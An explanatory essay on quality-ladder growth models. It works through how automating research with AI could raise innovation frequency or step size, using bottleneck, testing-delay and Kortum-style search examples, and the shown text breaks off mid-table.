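# Innovation frequency and innovation size under automated research

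## How quality-ladder models split growth into frequency and size

In quality-ladder models of economic growth, living standards rise because existing products and techniques improve in discrete steps. Each improvement builds on the one before and makes it obsolete. The growth rate is the number of improvements per year multiplied by the size of one improvement, measured in logarithms. Economists developed these models in the late 1980s to explain steady growth in rich countries. Some now use them to study artificial intelligence (AI), which can do part of the work of research and so could change the frequency of improvements, their size, or both.

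Aghion and Howitt set out the best-known quality-ladder model in *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1990), which *Econometrica* published in 1992. It earned them half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. Economists call these models Schumpeterian because "creative destruction" is Joseph Schumpeter's phrase for the way new products ruin the makers of old ones.

### One product and its ladder

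Grossman and Helpman (1989), in *Quality Ladders in the Theory of Growth*, use home music players as one example. The phonograph replaced the gramophone, and the compact disc player replaced the phonograph. Each machine is a rung on a ladder, with obsolete versions below and versions not yet invented above.

The lowest rung of the ladder has a quality of 1, and every improvement multiplies quality by the same number, the step factor γ. If γ is 1.10, each improvement is 10%, so quality is 1.10 after one success, 1.21 after two, and 1.331 after three. In Grossman and Helpman's model, one unit at quality 1.331 gives a buyer as much as 1.331 units at quality 1. The same arithmetic applies to inputs that only firms buy, and to cheaper ways of making an unchanged product, since lower costs also let firms supply more service for the same money.

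Economists model the arrival of steps on a quality ladder as a Poisson process, the standard description of events that happen at random but at a steady average rate. That rate is the innovation frequency, I, the expected number of successes per year on one ladder. In a very short interval of length dt, the chance of a success is I × dt, regardless of how long ago the last one occurred. If I = 0.2, the average wait is five years and the chance of a success in any given week is about 0.4%, even after four years without one.

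Innovation frequency, I, depends on how much research firms do. In the basic models I = aR, where R is research input and a is research productivity, so doubling research doubles the frequency. Later models divide aR by an index of research difficulty that rises as firms climb the quality ladder. *Endogenous Growth without Scale Effects* (Segerstrom, 1998) built a model to explain why patent statistics had stayed roughly constant while R&D employment rose sharply.

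### The temporary monopoly

Firms pay for research because a success brings a monopoly, which lasts only until someone else succeeds. In Grossman and Helpman's model, every producer has the same unit cost, and the firm with the best version can charge up to γ times that cost before its customers go back to the previous version. With γ = 1.10, that firm's price is 10% above cost, and its profit is about 9% of sales.

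The leader does no further research. A second success would let it charge γ² times cost, but this would raise its profit by only about 8% of sales, while an outsider who made the same discovery would gain 9%. Outsiders therefore make all the discoveries, and each one displaces the current leader, so the innovation frequency is also the rate at which leading firms lose their place.

This threat enters the value of an innovation directly. Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt (2015), in *The Schumpeterian Growth Paradigm*, write that value as

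V = π / (r + I),

where π is the yearly profit and r is the interest rate. At an interest rate of 5%, a monopoly that nobody could ever displace would be worth 20 years of profit. With I = 0.2 it is worth four years of profit, and with I = 2 it is worth about six months. A high frequency is good for growth and bad for each innovator, because the research of rivals cuts short the reward for one's own. The Nobel Prize's plain-language account, *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), describes the outcome as a balance: the prospect of a long stay at the top draws firms into research, and their research shortens the stay.

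### From single steps to a growth rate

The growth formula follows from the ladder and the Poisson process in three lines. Let q(t) be the quality of a product after t years and N(t) the number of successes so far. Every success multiplies quality by γ. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so every success adds the same amount, ln γ, to log quality:

ln q(t) = ln q(0) + N(t) × ln γ.

The expected number of successes in t years is I × t, and the expected gain in log quality is therefore I × t × ln γ. Dividing by t gives the average growth per year:

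g = I ln γ.

The log step, ln γ, nearly equals the percentage gain when improvements are small. For a 10% improvement, it is ln 1.10, or 0.0953. Similarly, if log quality grows by 0.019 a year, quality grows by about 1.9% a year.

Aghion and Howitt obtained this result for an economy with a single ladder. In their model, the logarithm of national output follows a random walk with drift, meaning that it moves in unpredictable jumps but has a steady average slope. That slope is the growth rate, which depends on the size and likelihood of innovations. Grossman and Helpman reached the same formula for an economy with a continuum of products, each on its own ladder. The symbol λ is the step factor in Grossman and Helpman's paper, but it is the productivity of a researcher in much of Aghion's work.

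The formula also appears in one of the most widely read papers on AI and growth, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017), which sets out the basic Schumpeterian model in an appendix before adding AI. A fixed number of people choose between manufacturing and research. Manufacturing workers make an intermediate good, final output is y = Ax^α, where x is the quantity of that good, and each innovation multiplies the productivity term A by γ. People move into research until its expected reward equals the manufacturing wage. The expected reward is the chance of a discovery times the value of the monopoly that follows, and that value allows for displacement by the next discoverer. This condition and the fixed labor supply determine how many people do research. Their number determines I, and growth is again I ln γ.

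### What the numbers look like

The cases below show what happens to growth when one of the two terms changes and the other stays put.

| Innovations per year (I) | Step factor (γ) | Log step (ln γ) | Growth per year (I ln γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.0953 | 1.91% |
| 2 | 1.0096 | 0.0096 | 1.91% |
| 0.4 | 1.10 | 0.0953 | 3.81% |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.1823 | 3.65% |
| 0.2 | 2.00 | 0.6931 | 13.86% |
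| 0.2 | 3.00 | 1.0986 | 21.97% |

One 10% improvement every five years produces the same growth as two improvements a year of just under 1% each, so we cannot tell from the growth rate alone which pattern an economy follows.

Doubling the frequency of innovations always doubles growth, but doubling their size raises growth by less than that, and the shortfall widens as steps get larger. With frequency held fixed, going from 10% to 20% steps raises growth from 1.91% to 3.65%, an increase of 91%, while going from 100% to 200% steps raises it by only 58%. This is because growth is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which each step multiplies quality. A 200% step triples quality, which is equivalent to 1.58 doublings.

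How much this damping matters for a whole economy depends on how its products combine. Grossman and Helpman assume that consumers spend the same share of their income on every product, whatever its quality. A product that improves greatly therefore gains no extra weight, and only the average of the logarithms of quality matters. In its scientific background to the 2025 award, the Nobel Prize committee (2025) instead assumes that buyers purchase more of the products that have improved most. Output is then proportional to average quality, without logarithms, and growth is I(γ − 1), where I is now the chance of an innovation on each ladder in a year. Moving from 100% steps to 200% steps then exactly doubles growth. If steps arrive every five years, 10% steps produce growth of 2.0% a year under the committee's assumption and 1.9% under Grossman and Helpman's, while 100% steps produce 20% and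 about 14%. Claims about very large innovations therefore depend partly on how buyers are assumed to respond to quality.

The comparisons in the table also hold frequency fixed while the step changes, and in the full models it would not stay fixed. Larger steps mean larger profit margins, which draw more people into research. Grossman and Helpman's solution for the frequency is

I = (1 − 1/γ)aL − ρ/γ,

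where L is the labor force and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. Suppose that the whole labor force, if it did nothing but research, would produce 2.4 innovations a year on each ladder, and that ρ is 2%. With 10% steps the frequency comes out at 0.2 and growth at 1.9%, as before. With 20% steps the profit margin nearly doubles, the share of people in research rises from 8% to 16%, and the frequency rises to 0.38. Growth is then 7.0%, almost twice the 3.65% in the table. Doubling research productivity instead, with steps still at 10%, gives a frequency of 0.42 and growth of 4.0%.

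The formula g = I ln γ is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever changes innovation frequency (I) or size (γ), but the two need not change independently. The jump to 7.0% also depends on the generous assumption that the thousandth researcher on a ladder is as productive as the first.

### Equal growth, unequal risk

Two ladders with the same growth rate can behave very differently. For example, a coarse ladder might have a 10% step every five years on average, and a fine ladder might average two steps a year of just under 1% each. On both, log quality rises by an expected 0.19 over ten years, equivalent to a quality increase of about 21%.

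The spread around that figure comes from the number of successes. In a Poisson process, the variance of the count equals its expected value. The coarse ladder expects two successes in ten years, with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. Each success adds 0.0953 to log quality, so the standard deviation of log quality is 0.135. The fine ladder expects 20 successes, with a standard deviation of √20, or 4.47, but its log step is much smaller, so the standard deviation of log quality is 0.043.

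The coarse ladder has a 14% chance of no progress in a decade and about the same chance of four or more successes, which would raise quality by at least 46%. On the fine ladder, a decade without progress is practically impossible. It has a 94% chance of 12 to 28 successes, which would raise quality by 12% to 31%.

The variance of log quality after T years is I × T × (ln γ)², which equals g × T × ln γ. For a given growth rate, the variance is proportional to the log step, ln γ, so a log step one tenth as large divides the standard deviation by √10, or about 3.2.

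Most of this risk can disappear across a whole economy. If 1,000 equally important ladders move independently, good luck on some offsets bad luck on others, and the standard deviation of their average is smaller by a factor of √1,000, or about 32. It falls to 0.004 for coarse ladders and 0.001 for fine ones, both tiny next to the expected gain of 0.19. Grossman and Helpman model the limiting case, a continuum of products, in which aggregate growth is perfectly smooth even though individual products keep overtaking one another.

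The averaging needs many independent ladders of similar weight. With four equal coarse ladders, the standard deviation is still 0.067. It is also 0.067 if one coarse ladder makes up half the economy and a thousand small ones share the rest, because adding small ladders does not reduce the variation from the large one. If a new material or a new kind of chip improves a thousand products on the same day, those thousand ladders behave like a single ladder.

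Aghion and Howitt's original economy is the extreme case, with a single quality ladder. Grossman and Helpman objected that a successful project in it improves all products at once and gives one innovator a monopoly across every industry. The objection is fair for a national economy, but a single ladder may suit a narrow field in which a few techniques account for most of the progress. In such a field, rare large steps would produce long stalls and sudden jumps that frequent small steps would not, and a forecast of the average rate of progress would be of little use for predicting any particular decade.

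### Automated research and the two terms

Research consists of different tasks, and some can be automated before others. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) builds this into a quality-ladder model in which a research project is a continuum of tasks. AI performs a given share of them, and human researchers perform the rest. Automated research means a rise in AI's share, up to the point where machines do every task. For research on AI itself, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists the main tasks as software engineering, running machine-learning experiments, replicating earlier research, and generating and selecting ideas.

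Automating research is separate from using AI to make goods or deliver services, which Aghion, Jones and Jones also model. A machine that packs boxes raises output of existing products, while one that designs experiments changes how fast products improve. In a quality-ladder model, automated research can change that rate only through the frequency of innovations, I, or their size, γ.

Some effects of AI are changes in innovation frequency. If software runs the same experiments that people would have run, but ten times as fast, research input rises and successes arrive sooner, though each is worth the same as before. Other effects are changes in innovation size. An AI system that connects two distant fields, or that picks the best of a million candidate molecules where a human team would have picked the best of a hundred, could make each success larger. AI may also raise one of the two while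 lowering the other. Bazzichi and his co-authors ask whether AI as a research assistant leads firms toward more radical combinations of ideas or more incremental ones.

AI's effect on growth depends on whether it raises the frequency of innovation, its size, or both. In the coarse ladder, growth is 1.9% a year. If AI made innovations ten times as frequent without changing their size, growth would be 19%. If it made them ten times as frequent but the typical improvement shrank from 10% to 1%, growth would be 2.0%, almost unchanged. If AI affected only size, a tenfold rise in growth would require every innovation to improve quality as much as ten old ones combined, a step factor of 1.10¹⁰, or about 2.6.

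## How automating research tasks raises the frequency of innovation

Developing a drug involves choosing a target in the body, designing molecules that act on it, making and testing them, and running trials on patients. AI may do some of these tasks cheaply, others badly, and some not at all. If each improvement stays the same size, automation raises growth only by making improvements more frequent.

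### The cost of one attempt

Bazzichi and colleagues model one attempt at an innovation as a fixed amount of research effort, to which every task contributes. AI's share of the tasks is s. Effort is the geometric mean of the output on all the tasks, so an attempt that leaves out one kind of task entirely comes to nothing. The cheapest way to make an attempt then costs

C = w^(1−s) × (p/m)^s,

where w is the wage, p is the price of AI and m is its productivity. The ratio p/m is what a firm pays for AI to do work that would cost w if people did it, so AI is worth using only when p/m is no higher than w. The geometric mean also fixes the spending shares. However cheap AI becomes, the firm spends a fraction s of its research budget on AI and the rest on people.

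Suppose firms on a ladder spend $10 million a year on research and people do all the work. Each attempt costs $1 million a year and has a 2% chance of success each year. The budget pays for ten attempts, so the innovation frequency is 0.2, as on the coarse ladder. If AI does half the tasks at a tenth of the human cost, an attempt costs $1 million × 0.1^0.5, or about $316,000. The budget then pays for 32 attempts, and the frequency rises to 0.63. With 10% steps, growth rises from 1.9% to 6.0% a year. If AI does those tasks at a hundredth of the human cost, an attempt costs $100,000, the frequency is 2, and growth is 19% a year.

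These figures assume that every attempt adds as much as the one before. In practice, the number of innovations grows more slowly than the number of attempts because rival teams duplicate some of each other's work. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024) discuss this effect, called "stepping on toes", in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*.

The research budget need not stay at $10 million either. When attempts become cheaper, more firms enter, and they keep entering until the expected reward from an attempt has fallen to its cost. The reward is the yearly chance of success, a, times the value of the monopoly, π/(r + I). Setting this equal to C gives

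I = aπ/C − r.

Suppose the interest rate is 5% and the frequency starts at 0.2. If AI does half of the tasks at a quarter of the human cost, C halves and the frequency more than doubles, to 0.45, even though each monopoly is now worth two years of profit instead of four. Total research spending rises by an eighth. This calculation holds the size of the step fixed, whereas firms in Bazzichi's model also choose how ambitious their projects are.

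### Tasks that AI cannot improve

If a firm spends a fixed share of its research budget on each task, the cost of an attempt falls toward zero as AI gets cheaper, even if people still do half of the tasks. The firm buys ever more AI work on the automated half, which makes up for scarce human work on the other half. This is hard to believe for most research. For example, a laboratory with a million molecule designs and one technician is still limited by how many molecules the technician can make and test.

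In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, who also wrote with Aghion in 2017, builds a model in which more of one kind of work cannot easily make up for a lack of another. A laboratory or firm has a fixed budget, takes wages and machine prices as given, and divides the budget among tasks to make the fastest progress. The rate of progress depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive the machines are at those tasks, and how strongly a slow task holds back the rest. Progress here can mean the growth of any outcome, such as longevity or a factory's productivity, and Jones does not split it into frequency and size. If the step factor stays the same, doubling the rate of progress means doubling innovation frequency.

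The strength of the bottleneck depends on which kind of average combines the tasks' outputs. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and output on one of them grows without limit, the geometric mean also grows without limit, but the harmonic mean never exceeds 2. Jones uses the harmonic mean in most of his examples. It is also the basis of Amdahl's law, a computer science rule that relates the speed of a whole system to the speed of its parts. If half of a program's running time is fixed, speeding up the other half can at most double the program's speed.

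Wages make up about two-thirds of research spending in the US and other rich countries, so Jones starts with a third of the budget going to machines and other non-labor inputs. If the machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, those tasks would no longer slow the work down, and progress would speed up by a factor of 1.5. The laboratory would also move the money it used to spend on machines to people, for another factor of 1.5. Progress would then be 2.25 times as fast, which is the most that improving the same machines can achieve.

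The same reasoning gives a general limit of 1/f² for the harmonic mean, where f is the share of the original budget spent on tasks AI does not improve. Jones works out four cases.

| Tasks at which machines become infinitely productive | Share of original budget on other tasks (f) | Limit on the speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the existing machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All existing machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
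| All existing machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| All existing machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

The case with half of the machine tasks accounts for equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, which better AI does not change. All four figures are for the initial jump in progress, before any change in how hard the next improvement is to find.

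Most of the gain from better machines comes early. If machines become ten times as productive at their existing tasks, progress is 1.7 times as fast. If they become a hundred times as productive, it is 2.0 times as fast, close to the limit of 2.25. Automating more tasks speeds up progress far more. Jones finds that progress cannot become ten times as fast until AI does about half of the tasks that people do now, no matter how good it is at them. To reach that speed, machines must also become about 100 times as productive if AI does 60% of those tasks, but only ten times as productive if it does 80%.

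Automation alone has limits too. If machines did half of the tasks with half of the budget, they would be no cheaper than people, and giving them the remaining tasks would gain nothing. If they did half of the tasks with a third of the budget, giving them the rest would make progress 2.25 times as fast.

Bottlenecks greatly reduce the effect of automation on the ladder with the $10 million budget. When spending shares are fixed, AI that does half of the tasks at a hundredth of the human cost lowers the cost of an attempt to $100,000. With the harmonic mean, the same AI lowers it only to about $300,000, so the frequency rises to 0.66 instead of 2, and growth to 6.3% instead of 19%. Even if the AI were free, an attempt would cost $250,000.

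To judge how strong the bottlenecks are in real research, Jones relies partly on estimates that he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor made in 2019 for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The median field was close to the harmonic mean. They studied differences among the people on a team, so applying the result to AI is an extrapolation. Jones also points to economics, his own field, where a computer can do in a minute a regression calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of the economy has not sped up in anything like that proportion. This is good evidence about a tool that does one task extremely well, but weaker evidence about AI systems that take over one task after another, since each new task lowers f. Jones expects large differences between fields. Very capable AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where thinking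 is nearly all of the work, but drug development and particle physics depend much more on experiments.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, are more optimistic than Jones about how the parts of research combine. They divide research into four stages (generating questions, generating ideas, designing candidates and testing them) and multiply the productivity of the stages together. Making design ten times as productive would then make research as a whole ten times as productive, which Jones's model rules out. But they too warn that experiments and clinical trials may limit overall gains for a long time. So far, they see the most potential for AI in design.

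### Ranking candidates before testing

Better design can raise the number of successes without more tests. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, call this prioritized search. A firm looks for something that works in a very large set of candidates, such as all the molecules chemists could make from a list of components. Just 30 components, each either included or left out, give more than a billion combinations. A predictive model, which can be a scientist's intuition or an AI system, gives each candidate a probability of success. The firm ranks the candidates and tests them one at a time from the top. It stops at the first success, or when the expected reward from the next test no longer covers its cost.

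For example, a firm might have ten candidates to test, with each test costing 5% of the value of a success. Scientists who cannot tell the candidates apart give each one a 10% chance. They succeed 65% of the time, after an average search of 6.5 tests. An AI system then gives one of the same candidates a 40% chance, another 30%, another 20%, and the remaining seven about 1.4% each. The probabilities still add up to 100%, so the candidates are no better as a group. But the last seven are no longer worth testing, so the firm tests at most three candidates, succeeds 66% of the time, and needs only two tests on average. With a fixed number of tests, a laboratory gets 3.3 times as many successes. In the formula I = aR, with research input R measured in tests, this is a rise in research productivity, a.

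Agrawal and colleagues also give a general condition under which a better ranking makes success more likely and searches shorter. If the firm keeps the same maximum number of tests, it is enough that the AI raises, at every point in the ranking, the chance that the firm has already succeeded. If the firm changes its maximum, it can lose one of these gains. It may find more candidates worth testing and search for longer, or rule out so many that it gives up sooner and succeeds less often. All successes are worth the same in their basic model, so the gain is in frequency, not size.

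Good predictions are of little use to a laboratory that cannot test them, so Agrawal and his co-authors treat testing capacity as the likely constraint. They compare testing candidates one after another with testing them all at once. Sequential testing is cheaper because the firm can stop when it succeeds, which in the example means two tests on average instead of three. Parallel testing is quicker because three tests take no longer than one. Firms therefore tend to test in parallel when tests are slow and in sequence when they are fast. Fast sequential testing may be more profitable overall, but moving to it takes investment and reorganization, so firms can get stuck with slow parallel testing. One way out is the "self-driving laboratory", in which robots run the experiments that an AI system proposes and the results improve the system's next predictions.

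### The time each step takes

Parallel testing shortens the search for an improvement, but not the test itself. Each step on a quality ladder also needs the one before it, so ten laboratories can search for the fourth step at the same time, but none can build the fifth until someone has reached the fourth.

Let τ be the time, in years, that every step needs for experiments, trials or construction, however much research firms do. Finding the improvement takes a further 1/(aR) years on average. The mean wait for a step is τ + 1/(aR), and the innovation frequency is therefore

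I = 1 / (τ + 1/(aR)).

As research input grows, the search time shrinks toward zero and the frequency approaches 1/τ, which it can never exceed.

The figures below are illustrative, not estimates for any industry. The fixed time is one year and the search at first takes four years on average, so a step arrives every five years on average, as on the coarse ladder. Each step is 10%.

| Research input | Mean search time (years) | Mean wait (years) | Innovations per year (I) | Increase in frequency | Growth per year |
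|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original level | 4 | 5 | 0.20 | – | 1.9% |
| 2 times | 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 1.7 times | 3.2% |
| 10 times | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.71 | 3.6 times | 6.8% |
| 100 times | 0.04 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 4.8 times | 9.2% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 5 times | 9.5% |

Ten times the research makes innovations 3.6 times as frequent, and another tenfold increase raises that frequency by only about a third. The gain from extra research depends on how much of the wait between innovations is still spent on search. At the original level of research, search makes up 80% of the wait, so 1% more research raises the frequency by about 0.8%. After a hundredfold increase, search makes up 4% of the wait, and the same 1% raises the frequency by only 0.04%.

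A fixed delay is a stricter limit than the bottlenecks in Jones's model, because money cannot shorten it. In his model, a laboratory can respond to a slow human task by moving money to it, so if a share f of the budget goes to tasks that AI cannot improve, the limit on the speedup is 1/f² rather than 1/f. When that share is a fifth, progress can become up to 25 times as fast, compared with only five times if a fifth of the waiting time is fixed.

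AI can speed up the search for new drugs, but it has not removed every delay in developing them. Rentosertib, for example, is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026) reported that it takes 12 to 18 months on average to settle on a drug candidate, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for traditional early-stage discovery, and that it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per program.

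In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received rentosertib in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally precedes approval. The company expects to enroll 320 patients at 47 centers in China and to study the drug over 52 weeks of treatment. More centers could speed up recruitment but could not shorten the treatment, because the main outcome is how fast patients lose lung capacity over those 52 weeks. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3 if conditions are favorable.

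In a rough calculation using the midpoints of these ranges, search takes 1.25 years instead of 3.25, and Phase 3 and approval take 3.5 years. If a traditional drug needs the same 3.5 years, the total for these stages falls from 6.75 years to 4.75. Search is 2.6 times as fast, but the stages together are only 1.4 times as fast, and even instant search would make them only 1.9 times as fast. Including the earlier trials, which come between search and Phase 3, would reduce the gain further.

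Firms can raise the ceiling of 1/τ by investing in faster tests, and regulators could raise it by accepting outcomes that show up sooner than a year's decline in lung capacity. Innovations can also arrive more often than 1/τ if steps overlap. A rival can start work on another lung drug before the rentosertib trial ends if it doesn't need the trial's results. The ceiling applies in full where each step depends on the result of the last one. For example, nobody had linked rentosertib's target to fibrosis before, so a company that wants to build on this approach may have to wait for the Phase 3 results to learn whether it helps patients.

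Near the ceiling, growth is approximately ln γ/τ, and more research adds almost nothing to growth through frequency. If every step takes at least three years, growth cannot exceed 3.2% a year with 10% steps, and growth of 10% a year would require 35% steps. Unless firms can shorten τ, only larger steps can add to growth. Cheap search can help firms find larger steps, because during one trial a firm can compare thousands of candidates for the next and enter only the best in that trial.

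## Research as a search among ideas of unequal value

Searching through more candidates leads to larger innovations only if some of the untried ideas are much better than the rest. The basic quality-ladder models rule this out, because every success multiplies quality by the same factor. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) instead models research as a search. Each discovery is a random draw from a distribution of possible techniques, and it counts as an innovation only if it beats the best technique in use. The frequency and size of innovations then both depend on how common very good ideas are and on how much people have already searched.

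### Discoveries and innovations

*Innovation as a search process*, a short textbook draft by Peter Howitt, fits Kortum's idea into the quality-ladder model. Researchers on a ladder make aR discoveries a year. The quality of a discovery follows a Pareto distribution, which also describes wealth and the sizes of cities, where a few values are far larger than the rest. The chance that a discovery has a quality above z is

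(X/z)^θ,

where X is the lowest quality a discovery can have and θ is the tail index. With θ = 4, one discovery in 16 is at least twice as good as the worst possible one, and one in 10,000 is at least ten times as good. With θ = 3, these odds improve to one in eight and one in 1,000.

If the technique in use has quality A, any discovery below A is a false start. The innovation frequency is the number of discoveries per year times the chance that a discovery beats A:

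I = aR(X/A)^θ.

Frequency therefore falls as quality rises. With θ = 4 and the same amount of research, innovations become 16 times rarer each time quality doubles. This is the simplest form of fishing out, equivalent to a difficulty index of D = (A/X)^θ.

The size of the steps does not fall. The chance that a discovery beats A by a factor of at least y is (X/yA)^θ. Dividing this by the chance that it beats A at all, (X/A)^θ, leaves y^(−θ), which contains neither X nor A. An innovation is just as likely to be a 20% improvement on the hundredth rung as on the first. The average proportional step is 1/(θ − 1), or 33% with θ = 4. Growth depends on the average log step, which is 1/θ, or 0.25, so

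g = I/θ.

Individual steps vary widely around these averages. With θ = 4, half of all innovations improve quality by less than 19%, while one in 16 at least doubles it.

In *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, the working-paper version of his model, Kortum (1994) proves that only a Pareto distribution keeps the distribution of proportional steps the same at every level of quality. He needs this property for a constant flow of innovations to produce constant growth.

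### Innovations as broken records

An innovation in this model is a record, meaning a draw that is better than all earlier ones. Each of the first hundred draws is equally likely to be the best, so the hundredth has a 1 in 100 chance of being a record. The expected number of innovations after K draws is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, which is close to ln K + 0.58. This gives an expected 5.2 innovations after 100 draws, 7.5 after 1,000 and 9.8 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of draws adds ln 10, or about 2.3, innovations.

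Averaged over many ladders, innovation frequency is this year's draws divided by all the draws so far. If research input stays constant, the total keeps growing and the frequency falls toward zero. If research input grows at a rate n, the total eventually grows at n too, and the ratio settles at n. The frequency is then n innovations per year on each ladder, and long-run growth is

g = n/θ.

Research productivity, a, has dropped out. It affects how high quality is, but not how fast quality grows in the long run.

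Like Segerstrom, Kortum wanted to explain why patenting stayed flat while research employment rose. In American industry, research employment grew by 3.6% a year between 1957 and 1989. Productivity also rose steadily. Kortum's model produces all three trends if inventors patent every innovation. Firms keep paying for research even though each success takes more work, because a patent is worth more in a larger economy. Flat patenting could also mean that firms patent a smaller share of their inventions than they used to. Kortum found little support for this in surveys of research managers, but he did not rule it out.

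The data do not determine the tail index, θ. If research accounts for all of the 1.3% yearly productivity growth in American private business, θ is about 2.8. Statistical studies of how productivity responds to accumulated research imply a θ of at least 10, in which case research accounts for less than 0.4 percentage points of growth a year. The model's innovation frequency also looks too low. In the model, new patents make old ones obsolete at a rate of 3.6% a year, but owners in Germany, France and the UK stop renewing older patents at rates of about 10% a year or more. Kortum attributes the gap to imitation, which his model leaves out.

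The examples below use θ = 4 and n = 4%. Each ladder then has 0.04 innovations a year, or one every 25 years, and quality grows by 1.0% a year.

### Ten times as many draws

Suppose AI permanently multiplies the number of draws per year by ten, and the number then goes on growing at 4% a year. At first the stock of past draws is the same as before, so the frequency jumps tenfold. But the new draws soon swell the stock, and each further record becomes harder to break. After t years the frequency is

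I = n / (1 − 0.9e^(−nt)).

The table follows the average ladder.

| Years after the change | Innovations per year (I) | Growth per year | Extra innovations so far | Quality relative to no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.04 | 1.0% | – | – |
| 0 | 0.40 | 10.0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 7.4% | 0.3 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 3.8% | 1.0 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2.5% | 1.4 | 1.41 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 1.7% | 1.8 | 1.56 |
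| 50 | 0.05 | 1.1% | 2.2 | 1.72 |
| Long run | 0.04 | 1.0% | 2.3 | 1.78 |

In the long run each ladder gains about 2.3 (ln 10) extra innovations. Each adds 0.25 to log quality, so together they add 0.58 and leave quality 1.78 times as high as it would have been. This is a level effect, since growth returns to 1.0% a year even though researchers still make ten times as many draws as they otherwise would.

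Growth returns to its old rate slowly, however. Five years after the change, it is still almost four times that rate, so economists with only those five years of data could easily mistake a level effect for a growth effect.

### When very good ideas are rarer

Outstanding ideas are much rarer under an exponential distribution than under a Pareto distribution, because each extra unit of quality, rather than each doubling, cuts the odds of finding an idea at least that good by the same factor. This changes the size of innovations but not their frequency for a given history of research, since the record-breaking rule holds for any continuous distribution. In the exponential case, with a suitable choice of units, a new record beats the old one by one unit on average, whatever the old record was. That is a 20% improvement when quality is 5 and a 2% improvement when quality is 50. Ten times as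 many draws eventually add 2.3 units, which raises a quality of 5 by 46% but a quality of 50 by less than 5%.

Even if research input grows by 4% a year forever, quality on such a ladder rises by a constant number of units each year, so its growth rate falls toward zero. Charles Jones (2023) shows in *Recipes and Economic Growth* how growth can continue anyway. He treats ideas as recipes that combine ingredients. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes, and each new ingredient doubles the number.

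The best of K draws from the exponential distribution has a quality of about ln K. N ingredients make 2^N recipes, so the best recipe has a quality of about N ln 2, or 0.69N. Quality is therefore proportional to the number of ingredients. If researchers work through 2% more ingredients each year, quality also grows by 2% a year.

With 100 ingredients, the best recipe has a quality of about 69. Growth of 2% a year requires two new ingredients a year, which lead to about 1.4 innovations of 1.4% each. With 1,000 ingredients, quality is about 693, and the same growth requires 20 new ingredients a year, which lead to about 14 innovations of 0.14% each. Innovations are then ten times as frequent and a tenth as large. In Kortum's model, by contrast, steady growth comes from innovations with a constant frequency and a constant average size.

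Patent counts give some support to each pattern. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, as Kortum's model predicts. In 2019 they received 186,000. Charles Jones takes this later rise as evidence for his own model, but accepts that legal changes may have altered what counts as a patent.

Nobody could evaluate all 2^N recipes, since 100 ingredients already give more than 10^30. Jones argues that researchers can dismiss most combinations at once because they are plainly bad. The economist George Akerlof's example was chicken ice cream. Chess grandmasters likewise find good moves without examining most of the possible ones. If such filtering works, the number of recipes that need serious attention may grow no faster than the number of researchers. But the filtering has to keep improving as the number of possible recipes grows, and the model does not explain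 how researchers manage that.

The result also depends on the shape of the tail. Normal and exponential distributions both lead to steady growth when the number of recipes doubles with each ingredient. With some thinner tails, growth slows down even with this much search. With a Pareto tail, the growth rate itself would rise exponentially. Growth would therefore explode if ideas follow a Pareto distribution and AI could evaluate combinations as fast as new ingredients create them. This does not happen in Kortum's model because the number of draws grows only as fast as research input.

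### What AI could change about the search

The tenfold example changed only the number of draws. AI might also make the draws better, for example by rejecting hopeless candidates before anyone tests them. In Kortum's model, this means a higher X.

In this model, better draws make steps more frequent, not larger. If X doubles and θ = 4, a draw is 2⁴ = 16 times as likely to beat the current technique, provided that technique is at least as good as the new minimum. The draws that succeed still beat it by 33% on average. Doubling X therefore has the same effect as making 16 times as many draws. The frequency jumps sixteenfold and then falls back, and quality ends up twice as high. Charles Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, finds the same equivalence in a related model, where the scale of the Pareto distribution and the number of draws affect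 output only through their product.

Slow trials are an exception because they can turn more frequent innovations into larger ones. Suppose that, during one trial, a firm screens nine times as many new candidates as anyone has tried on that ladder before, ranks them correctly, and enters only the best one in the next trial. That candidate has a 90% chance of beating the current product. The expected gain in log quality is 0.58, equivalent to a 78% improvement. The 2.3 innovations that would otherwise have come one by one arrive in a single step. Ranking errors would reduce the gain.

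Only a change in the tail index, θ, affects the average size of an innovation at every level of quality. If θ falls from 4 to 3, the average log step rises from 0.25 to 0.33, and long-run growth rises from n/4 to n/3. Innovations also become more frequent for a time, because the chance that a draw beats the current technique rises from (X/A)⁴ to (X/A)³. If A is ten times X, the chance becomes ten times as high.

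| Change | Frequency at first | Frequency in the long run | Average log step | Long-run growth per year | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 1.0% | – |
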